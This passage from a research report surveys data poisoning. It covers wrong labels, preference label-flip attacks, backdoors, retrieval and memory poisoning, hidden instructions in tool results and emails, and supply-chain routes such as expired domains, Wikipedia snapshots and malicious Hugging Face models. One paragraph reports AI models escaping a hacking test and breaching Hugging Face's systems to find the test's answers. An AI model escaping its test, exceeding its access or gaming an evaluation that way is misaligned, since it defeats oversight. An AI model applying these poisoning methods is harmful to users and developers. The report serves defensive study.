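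Other errors come from a rule applied many times. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an audit of MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, in which automated reviewers flagged 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6%) as likely errors. Common causes were extracting the wrong facts and combining facts with the wrong logic. The flagged answers covered 40 of the 55 kinds of calculation. In an early check, physicians agreed with the reviewers in all seven cases, which is encouraging, but seven cases are too few to confirm the rate.

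*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong labels by comparing 114 models on seven benchmarks. Stronger models should answer a sound question correctly more often than weaker ones. If they instead give the official answer less often, that answer is probably wrong. This method flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those it could analyse, but 32% in one set of chat comparisons. Another language model, reviewing the judgements of several strong models, considered 81% of the flagged questions wrong or a matter of taste. That check is not fully independent, because strong models may share a mistake.

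Land and Bikel inspected the flagged questions by hand and found many errors that came from how the benchmarks were built. Some benchmark builders had marked an answer as better because it obeyed a formatting rule, even though the rejected answer was better overall. Others had copied questions from older datasets, including the mistakes, and sometimes generated many variants of each. One wrong label in an older dataset can therefore become dozens in a new benchmark without anyone tampering with the data.

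Automated audits can also miss most labeling errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two automated judges together found about two-thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator had identified in one part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, but almost none of those in another collection, ImageNet-A.

### Errors in preference data

Post-training comparisons are pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the pairs train a reward model, which scores answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. With either method, reversing a mark pushes training towards the worse answer in that pair.

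Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF, a public set of 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic. They tested whether showing a model one conversation's label made the labels on similar conversations more or less likely, and flagged the 5.3% of pairs that fitted their neighbours worst or looked least plausible on their own. A language model then judged each flagged pair alongside a conflicting neighbour and found 3,873 flawed records, 2.4% of the dataset. In some, the annotator had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

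The number of errors found depends heavily on the judge. The judge also faulted 14.9% of randomly chosen records, which would mean about 24,000 errors in the whole dataset if it was right. In the separate test set, one judge confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three judges confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. Many of these labels have no definite correct value because people disagree about which answer is better.

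The flawed records did surprisingly little damage. After training on the full dataset, including these records, a 9-billion-parameter model agreed with only 41% of the labels that the judge had called wrong, compared with 71% of the labels in a clean sample. Correcting the flawed records raised accuracy on the original test set only from 68.5% to 69.0%. The far larger number of correct labels seems to outweigh scattered mistakes.

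### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers first studied deliberate label flips on much simpler models. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary whose position depends on the examples that lie near it or on the wrong side of it. Flipping a label can put an example on the wrong side, so a few well-chosen flips may move the boundary a long way. Biggio and co-authors compared random and adversarial flips in 2011, and in 2012 Xiao and co-authors looked for the flips that would raise the error most within a fixed budget.

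An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only labels. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks that leave every input unchanged and relabel chosen examples, such as all those that mention a certain name. The model then misbehaves on similar inputs without any artificial trigger. In 2023, Jha, Hayase and Oh changed about 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and none of the images, which planted a backdoor that responded almost every time to a trigger absent from the training data. In what Fendley and colleagues call a "clean label" attack, the attacker instead alters inputs while every label looks correct to a person, so a label audit would find nothing wrong.

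In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider the most realistic attacker on preference data to be a malicious annotator, who cannot write the questions or answers but can choose which answer to mark as better. They first used an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a chatbot's answers longer, then looked for a way to get the same effect with fewer flips. The table shows how much longer the answers became than those of a model trained on the original labels.

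| Dataset | Model | Longer answers with 5% flipped | Labels flipped in cheaper attack | Longer answers with cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 4.3% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29% | 4.5% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 25% | 4.6% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 3.5% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 108% | 3.5% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 163% | 4.0% | 127% |

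The attacker can get by with fewer flips because different sets of flips can have the same effect. In the simplest case, a reward model represents each answer as a fixed list of a few thousand numbers, called features, and learns a weight for each one. The labels influence those weights only through certain sums over all the pairs. With 160,800 pairs and about 4,000 features, many sets of flips produce the same sums, and the attacker can choose the smallest set. The attack did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset with fewer training pairs than features.

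The test used longer answers as a harmless stand-in for traits that an attacker might care about more. It also favored the attacker, who could see the entire dataset and flip any label in it. An annotator who handles 5% of the pairs could flip labels only on the pairs they were assigned. Even the smaller attack on HH-RLHF needed more than 5,500 flips.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and co-authors that an attacker who adds new preference pairs, instead of flipping existing ones, must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset. Changing a chatbot's general preferences may therefore depend on the poison rate, as damage to general quality does, rather than on the poison count, as simple backdoors do.

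*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a narrower attack on preferences, in which a compromised training service finds the examples about one topic in a customer's data and reverses their labels. The reward model then learns the wrong preferences on that topic, but its average test score across all topics might barely change. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), few defences for training on a fixed set of preferences address targeted attacks rather than random annotation errors.

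### When the test labels are wrong

Wrong labels in a test set leave the model as it was but mislead the people who decide whether to use it.

Suppose the bank compares two loan models on 10,000 test loans, of which 200 are fraudulent loans from the fictitious employer that a corrupt contractor has labelled "repaid". On the 9,800 genuine loans, the sound model is right 95% of the time and the compromised one 94%. The sound model rejects all 200 forged loans and the compromised one approves them. Their scores are

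Sound model: (0.95 × 9,800 + 0)/10,000 = 93.1%

Compromised model: (0.94 × 9,800 + 200)/10,000 = 94.1%

The bank would pick the compromised model. Having someone else label the test set would help, but getting a larger test set from the same contractor would not.

Honest errors can also distort safety decisions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined the 27.6% of that programming benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. OpenAI uses capability measurements when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the safety case. Tests that reject correct work make a model seem less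 capable than it is, so a developer relying on them might release it with too few safeguards.

### What a wrong label reveals about intent

An audit can establish that a label is wrong, but seldom why the annotator chose it. When an annotator in HH-RLHF preferred harmful instructions to a refusal, they may have misclicked, read the guidelines in an unusual way or tried to corrupt the model, and the record would be the same in each case.

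The pattern of wrong labels helps only a little in distinguishing accidents from attacks, since a faulty import script can concentrate its errors on one kind of record just as an attacker would. Land and Bikel had a similar problem with Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model that agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong in preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. It might have trained on the test data by accident, or its developers might have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not determine the cause from the model's answers alone, and Skywork had not released the training data.

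Knowing who assigned each label, when, and under what instructions would help distinguish attacks from accidents. If one account had assigned all the suspicious labels, an investigator could look at its other work or question its owner. Many datasets contain only the final labels, so an analyst counting attacks cannot reliably exclude accidents.

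## Experiments on data read during operation

Unlike poisoned documents or wrong labels in a training set, altered operational data can change a system's behaviour without retraining. Besides the store of lending rules, the assistant for the bank's loan officers may read its notes from earlier conversations and the results of tools such as an email search.

Because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel, an attacker who plants text in any of these places can mislead it with false information or give it a command that it follows.

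### Getting retrieved and being believed

A retrieval system usually converts every text in its store into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the question, and passes the few closest texts to the model. A planted text must be among those few, and it must then sway the answer. The chance of success is the product

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(sways the answer, if retrieved)

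If the system retrieves the attacker's text for 60% of the relevant questions, and the text changes the answer in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time. Halving either probability halves the success rate, so a defender can work on whichever is easier to reduce.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test. They assumed an attacker who knows the question in advance and can add texts to the database, but cannot read it or query the model. For each of 100 questions per database, they planted five texts supporting a false answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions with a database of 2.7 million texts, 99% with 5.2 million and 91% with 8.8 million.

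Their comparisons show why both conditions matter. In the smallest database, planted texts that only repeated the question reached the model every time but produced the false answer for 3% of questions. The system never retrieved strings optimised to force the answer, and attacks using them succeeded 2% of the time. It retrieved about half of the ordinary false passages, which had nothing added to match the question, and 69% of attacks using them succeeded.

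Five texts among 2.7 million is a poison rate of about 0.0002%. But the system passed only five texts to the model, and nearly all of them were planted, so the poison rate in what the model read was close to 100%. Because retrieval selected the planted texts, the size of the database did not dilute them. The high share of planted texts also made the test easier for the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the method works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved.

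### One planted text against newer models

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) limited the attacker to a single text of at most 100 words. They used 100 questions from each of three collections, and the system answered all 300 correctly when nobody had tampered with the store. The table shows the range of success rates across the collections for three of the five attacks they compared.

| Model | Plain false claim | Direct instruction | False claim presented as an update |
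|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–59% | 36–57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 91–99% | 80–91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 53–57% | 69–91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 34–43% | 46–60% |

Newer models were not always safer, as GPT-5.2 was far easier to mislead than the older GPT-4o. The most effective attack also differed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would have to guess which attack to use, or plant several kinds of text.

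Defences varied just as much. One has the model check the retrieved passages against its own knowledge before answering. It cut the success rates of all five attacks on GPT-5.2 to between 4% and 12%, but on the smaller GPT-5-mini they still succeeded 31% to 77% of the time. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested no defences on GPT-5.5. A defence that relies on the model's own knowledge also suits trivia better than the bank, because the model has never seen the bank's internal lending rules. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports that a similar defence makes the model substantially less useful when it has to rely on the retrieved texts. The paper's own attack, which disguises the planted documents, succeeded on average 61.8% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

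Most of these success rates count any answer that contains the false claim, even one that mentions it in order to reject it. Zou and colleagues found that this measure agreed closely with human judgement, but it is less accurate when models reject claims in the text they retrieve. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same answers from Llama-3-8B in two ways. With one planted text, 60 of 100 answers contained the false claim, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it. A filtering defence left the first count at 60 but reduced the second to 11. Telling the model to be careful about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61. The high figures for GPT-5.5 may therefore include some answers that mentioned the false claim only to reject it.

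Which defences work depends on the number of planted texts. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted text but none with five, when almost everything retrieved was poisoned. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for groups of suspiciously similar texts. With five planted texts per question, its filter removed 87% to 100% of them, and GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer to at most 13% of questions. But the filter only removes groups of three or more, so a lone planted text would probably get past it. Voting among separately read passages, a method related to Levine and Feizi's partition method, fails once planted texts are the majority.

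### What happens before the model reads the text

Many experiments put the planted text directly into the model's input, which sets the first probability to 1. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published attacks on a product search system, each designed to get one product recommended. The system retrieved ten products, Qwen3-8B reranked them, and the same model wrote the final answer from the top five.

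About 80% of the altered product descriptions survived retrieval. Final success rates ranged from below 2%, for attacks that add optimised strings of characters, to about 54%, for persuasive text written by another model. A blunt command to the model succeeded about 44% of the time when the researchers skipped retrieval, but only 15% of the time in the full system, because the added words made the description a worse match for shoppers' queries. The persuasive text gained slightly from retrieval because it repeated the shopper's query. These figures come from one fairly small model and one kind of search, but they suggest that tests without retrieval overstate the success of many attacks. The mix of search methods can also matter. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), combining keyword search with search by meaning blocked every attempt at one optimised attack.

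On the open web, an attacker cannot simply add a text to the store, but can comment on a page that the system is likely to find. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many web searches and write a report. They simulated the attack by adding about 13 words, recommending an invented product or service, to the search result for one frequently retrieved page. For one open system running GPT-4o-mini, the altered result turned up in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of those reports mentioned the invention:

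0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 30.7%

Once an agent had read the text, the attack's success rate varied by topic. Depending on the system, 67% to 100% of reports mentioned a fake roadside assistance service, but at most 30% mentioned a fake cryptocurrency. Excluding all pages that the public can write to stopped the attack but also made the reports worse.

### Instructions hidden in content

False information can mislead a person who reads the answer, but a hidden command matters most when the system can act. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and added an attacker's instruction to one tool result, such as an email the agent had opened. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna followed an untuned instruction in the same session 21% to 25% of the time.

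The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent is allowed to do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) compares agents that can only draft text with agents that hold passwords for cloud services and code repositories. The same email could deceive both, but only the second kind could delete anything. A 20% success rate would be intolerable if the bank's assistant could read customers' emails and also send payments, but it might do very little harm if the assistant could only summarise the emails for a loan officer.

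### Poisoned memory

An agent with memory writes notes at the end of a session and retrieves relevant ones before the next. It can then treat an instruction it read once as a fact about its user. Suppose an email falsely states that the customer wants all invoices copied to a certain address. Without memory, the agent might leak one invoice, but if it stores the claim as a preference, it may leak every later one too.

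In early memory attacks, the attacker could write to the memory directly or had the user's password. An attacker who poisons a tool result needs neither, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used outside documents and web pages to make assistants store false memories about their users, and succeeded up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5.

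A stored false memory affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent later retrieves it and acts on it. Yang and colleagues followed one poisoned tool result through five memory systems and measured each step. The agents stored some version of the instruction in 61% to 99% of runs and retrieved it in 33% to 90% of later tasks, but it changed their behaviour in only 8% to 21% of later tasks. As in document retrieval, the share of tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which agents act on what they retrieve. In A-MEM, the most affected system, agents retrieved the poison in 89.8% of later tasks and acted on it in 23.4% of those, or 21% of all later tasks.

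The researchers then had another model tune the instruction to each memory system, which raised the range to between 9% and 46%. In one system, Mem0, the tuned version succeeded less often in the original session (10% instead of 21%) and more often in later tasks (21% instead of 8%). Testing only the agent's immediate response would therefore have made the tuned version look weaker, although it was more dangerous.

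A full memory offers some protection because harmless notes compete with the poisoned one. When the agents already remembered about 50 harmless conversations, the attack affected no more than about 5% of later tasks. The risk can still add up over many tasks. In the worst-affected system, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

*MemPoison* (2026) found that filters inspecting each note as the agent writes it work poorly against attacks more complicated than a single false statement. Several notes may each look harmless and cause trouble only when the agent retrieves them together. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise found that existing defences against hidden instructions cover memory only partly.

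### Systems that keep learning from use

Retrieval and memory do not change the model's weights. But some systems are also retrained on inputs they receive during operation, so an attacker can poison the model by submitting inputs as a customer, without access to a dataset.

Suppose the bank has a monitor that flags any transfer above twice an account's running average, and that each accepted transfer moves the average a tenth of the way towards its own size. The average is $1,000, so the limit is $2,000. A fraudster who controls the account sends just under $2,000, and the average becomes

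0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $1,100

The limit is now $2,200. If the fraudster keeps sending transfers just under the limit, the limit grows by 10% each time. After 25 transfers it is about $21,700. The monitor will then accept a transfer ten times larger than it would have at the start, without having raised an alarm. Genuine transfers in between would pull the average back and slow the attack, so a model that pools many customers is harder to move than one that follows a single account. A fixed upper limit would stop the attack, because the fraudster's transfers cannot shift it.

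Recovery is also harder than with a document store. The bank would have to restore an earlier version of the monitor and replay the genuine transfers since then, which is possible only if it kept both. The same problem arises on a longer timescale when a developer trains a chatbot's next version on conversations with the current one. Deleting a conversation from the logs after training would not remove its effect on the new version.

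### How operational poisoning compares with training poisoning

Researchers have mostly studied these attacks separately, with different models and measures of success, so a comparison can only be rough.

| | Training data | Document store | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest attacks that worked | About 250 documents, for a simple backdoor in pretraining | One text, for a chosen question | One tool result |
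| Delay | Until the next training run and release | Until the system indexes or finds the text | Often the next session |
| Persistence | As long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens it | Until someone deletes the text or better ones outrank it | Until someone deletes the entry or others crowd it out |
| Removal | Retrain, or train further | Delete the text | Delete the entry and all its copies |
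| Evidence | Changed weights, and the training data if the developer kept them | The text, and logs of what the system retrieved | The entry, perhaps in the agent's own words |

Poisoning data that a system reads during operation seems to require far fewer resources than poisoning pretraining data, but it usually achieves less. One planted text affects a few questions in the systems that retrieve it, while a backdoor from pretraining reaches everyone who uses the model or builds on it. Fast feedback probably matters more to the attacker than the number of documents. An attacker who poisons a web page can often ask a public chatbot the targeted question soon afterwards, see whether the attack worked and try again, whereas one who poisons pretraining data may wait months for a single result.

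Memory is harder to clean than a document store because the poison can spread. After an agent acts on a planted instruction, it may record what it did, and that record becomes another poisoned entry, which would remain if the original were deleted. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, at least one retrieved entry was such a record in about 40% of the cases where A-MEM retrieved the untuned poison.

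Attacks through data read during operation are easier to investigate than poisoned training data, provided the evidence has been kept. An investigator can examine the exact passage that preceded a bad answer, whereas the effect of a training document is mixed into the weights. But an attacker can delete a web comment after the attack, and a memory system may rewrite a stranger's email as a user's preference and drop the source. Matsuoka adds that a backdoor in the weights, a poisoned memory and a transient hidden instruction can all produce the same record of tool use, though each needs a different repair. Replacing the model, for example, would not remove a poisoned memory.

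### Data risk or design flaw

Researchers disagree about whether attacks of this kind belong in the data share at all. The case for including them is that the attacker changes only data: no code, weights or settings. Zhurekbay and colleagues accordingly describe a document store as part of the "data layer" that attackers can target. McGraw's 60% covered operational data, so it would presumably include them. (The 95% he later reported for operation concerned exposed data, so these experiments do not test it.)

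The opposing view is that reading hostile text should be harmless, and becomes dangerous only because someone built a system that acts on it. Security engineers already think this way about SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. They blame the program that ran the commands, not the form's contents. Matsuoka's analysis supports this view because it studies the whole system and makes the damage depend on the authority that the system grants. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), like NIST, reserves the term "data poisoning" for training samples and puts manipulated inputs in a separate class.

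The argument for checking sources fits false documents better, because a system that answers from documents has to rely on them to some extent, and no design can fully protect it from a convincing false one. The argument for safer design fits hidden commands better. The bank's assistant never needs to follow instructions in a customer's email, and a separate program could refuse any payment that a loan officer had not approved, however persuasive the email was.

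The choice of what to count can change data's share of losses severalfold. Suppose the bank expects its assistant to cause $1 million a year in security losses: $100,000 from poisoned training data, $150,000 from false documents, $250,000 from hidden instructions and $500,000 from everything else. Data's share is 10% if only training data counts, 25% if false documents count too, and 50% if hidden instructions also count.

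Even under the widest definition, data's share of losses depends on the system's design. If the bank stops the assistant from sending payments and losses from hidden instructions fall to $50,000, data's share drops from 50% to 37.5% ($300,000 of $800,000), although the emails and documents are as contaminated as before.

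## Measurements of data supply chains and provenance records

Researchers have estimated P(entry), the probability that enough poison reaches a real training set, by tracing how data reach a developer and looking for places where a stranger could change the data. Poisoning experiments do not measure this probability.

### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images is expensive and copying other people's images raises privacy and copyright problems. Users download the images themselves, and what they get may differ from what the maintainers saw when they built the list.

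Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out what it would cost to exploit this gap with an attack they named split-view poisoning. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new pictures at the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are stored in the index. The team looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. The table shows five of the datasets. The fourth column gives the share of each dataset that $1,000 would buy, multiplied by the dataset's size.

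| Dataset (year) | Images on expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy | Images that $1,000 would buy | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 | at least 15 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 | at least 5 |
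| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 | at least 7 |

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of images hosted on expired domains that anyone can buy, while large datasets have far more such images in absolute terms. Which kind is easier to poison depends on whether the attack needs to control a certain fraction of the images or a certain number of them. Even a new dataset is exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

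At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. To test whether poisoning so few images could affect a model, the team trained an image model on a private copy of the dataset after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They chose images that already had captions suited to the attack and were hosted on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as explicit, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

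An attack of this kind affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with "not found". They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. By this strict rule, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They could not tell from the logs how many of those downloads led to a trained model that anybody used.

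Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in CC-3M, owned by a domain speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. This is mildly reassuring, but about 175 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed in some way within months of release, so a small attack would have been easy to miss.

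The researchers proposed that the index include a cryptographic hash of each original picture, a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents. The download tool can then discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. They told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six datasets now include hashes. They also added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

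The check is expensive in data, though, because websites constantly resize and re-encode their pictures for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but 1.8 million of those had changed. A strict downloader would discard

1.8/2.9 ≈ 62%

of the images it could still obtain. A more tolerant kind of fingerprint, which ignores small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that matches it.

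Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, included hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. Three more datasets, released after the researchers first published their findings, did not include hashes.

### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, not on the live site. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false statement that is online when the snapshot process copies the page stays in that snapshot permanently. Because the process runs on a predictable schedule, an attacker can time an edit to be copied before editors undo it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

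"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated, without making any edits, that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. It based this on how accurately an outsider could predict when the snapshot process would copy each article, and how long editors had taken to revert bad edits over 18 months. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English.

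The 6.5% is best read as the chance that a single edit ends up in a snapshot. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in one snapshot would need to make about 3,800 edits (250/0.065) within a day or so, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before they finished. The estimate doesn't account for such blocks, and it assumes one attempt per article, whereas an attacker targeting only a few articles could keep trying.

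The damage depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 language model. According to Graf and colleagues, it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters they tested. Poisoning 6.5% of that share would affect about 0.004% of the corpus. The danger is greater for languages with little other text online, because models for those languages rely more on Wikipedia.

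Wikipedia could defend itself by copying articles in random order. If the copying took 24 hours and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, an attacker who could not predict the order would miss about 90% of the time:

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. On past data, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Neither defence would stop a subtle edit that human editors consider correct.

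### Comments on ordinary web pages

Both attacks depend on knowing in advance which pages a dataset will include. Most pretraining text comes from much broader web crawls, where an attacker has to guess which pages will be included. In 2026 Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities: that the page has comments, that the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the corpus's filters.

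They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many corpora. Of the comments they planted for their filtering experiment, 71.9% survived extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which is feasible with automated posting. An attacker would more likely target pages with comments, in which case the first factor would no longer apply and about 6,300 pages would be enough, provided the crawler visited them again.

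Other assumptions in the estimate probably make the attack look easier than it is. A page that displays comments may accept them only from registered users, or a moderator may delete spam before the crawler arrives. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, but they set up their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments, and found that its default settings allowed anonymous comments. They also tested only one set of filters, and large AI companies may use their own crawlers and stricter rules.

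The same method ruled out advertisements as another route. Advertisers can also place text on other people's websites, but browsers load most advertisements after the page itself. Common Crawl saves the page before they load, so the advertisements never reached the extracted text.

Hashes offer little protection here because no one has reviewed an original version of the page to compare with. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments or filter them separately, and be more suspicious of text that appears between two crawls of the same page.

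### Model and dataset hubs

Developers also download finished models and datasets from public hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Anyone can open an account and upload files. Some model formats can contain program code as well as weights, and the code runs when a user loads the file.

Estimates of how many models are malicious vary widely. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 recently uploaded models from three hubs and watched what each did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and cite an earlier study, MalHug, which found 91 on the same hub. The Next Web (2026) reported that the security company Protect AI has flagged far more in its own scans. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, described a scan by the Malspark project that covered every public model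 on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found only five malicious ones.

| Scan | Models | Models reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | more than 4 million | 51,700 with "unsafe or suspicious" issues | about 1.3% |
| Ali and Case | 145,000 | 41 malicious | 0.028% |
| MalHug | more than 705,000 | 91 malicious | 0.013% |
| Malspark | 3,273,389 | 5 malicious | 0.00015% |

The highest share is more than 8,000 times the lowest, mostly because the scans counted different things. Protect AI's number includes anything that looks risky, such as a function that a harmless model might also use. Ali and Case counted only models with harmful behaviour, and only two of their 41 were real-world malware. Timing also affected the shares, because Ali and Case checked new uploads from a six-week period, while Malspark counted what was on the site on a single day, after Hugging Face had had time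 to remove older malware.

Detection rates also vary widely between tools. Of the 41 malicious models, one widely used scanner detected 29% and another detected 93%. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses in its own checks, detected 56%. These percentages are probably too high for all the tools, because the 41 exclude any malicious model that Ali and Case's own system missed.

Most of these scans reveal little about poisoned data. They look mostly for ordinary malicious code carried in a model file, and a backdoor in the weights would do nothing suspicious to the computer when a scanner loaded it. Safer file formats that hold only weights block the code but would not block the backdoor. Malspark's five models are a borderline case. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the attackers had altered the chat template, a small script that prepares each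 prompt for the model. In three of the models, the template contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a program whenever the user typed a common phrase. The attackers made the system follow hidden instructions without retraining it.

Popularity is a poor sign that a file is safe. Malspark's five models had 2,428 downloads in total, but some of those downloads were of a version without the trigger. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model became one of the most popular items on Hugging Face, with 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered it, considered those figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Publishing in bulk is also easy. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*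 describes 175 accounts that hosted 3,501 fake pages, all created on one day.

An intruder who broke into the hub itself could do more, by altering files that users already trust. In July 2026, intruders got into Hugging Face's internal systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) reported that they uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the software that processes uploads. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for the answers to it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The malicious dataset worked as a software exploit and poisoned no model, so an analyst could reasonably count the incident under data or under software.

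### Labelling vendors

Labelling companies, which may supply much of a model's post-training data, are harder to study from outside because their work is private.

Most of what is known about training-data vendors comes from security lapses. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, kept confidential client documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and that anyone with the link could also edit some of its documents. In spring 2026 Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training data, confirmed a security incident that it linked to malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source package.

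The public accounts of both cases describe exposed information, not altered labels. The cases are still relevant to poisoning because an attacker who reads a client's labelling instructions learns what the reviewers will check, and one who steals an annotator's password could submit labels in that person's name. An attacker may also be able to sign up as an annotator without breaking in, because vendors recruit many of their annotators online. Neither case is enough to estimate how often such attacks occur, which would require knowing how many vendors there are, how often intruders get in, and how often they can change data as well as read it.

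### What hashes, signatures and other records prove

Provenance tools are meant to close these routes or at least leave evidence when someone uses them. Each tool proves only a limited claim about the data, which is not enough to show that the data are safe.

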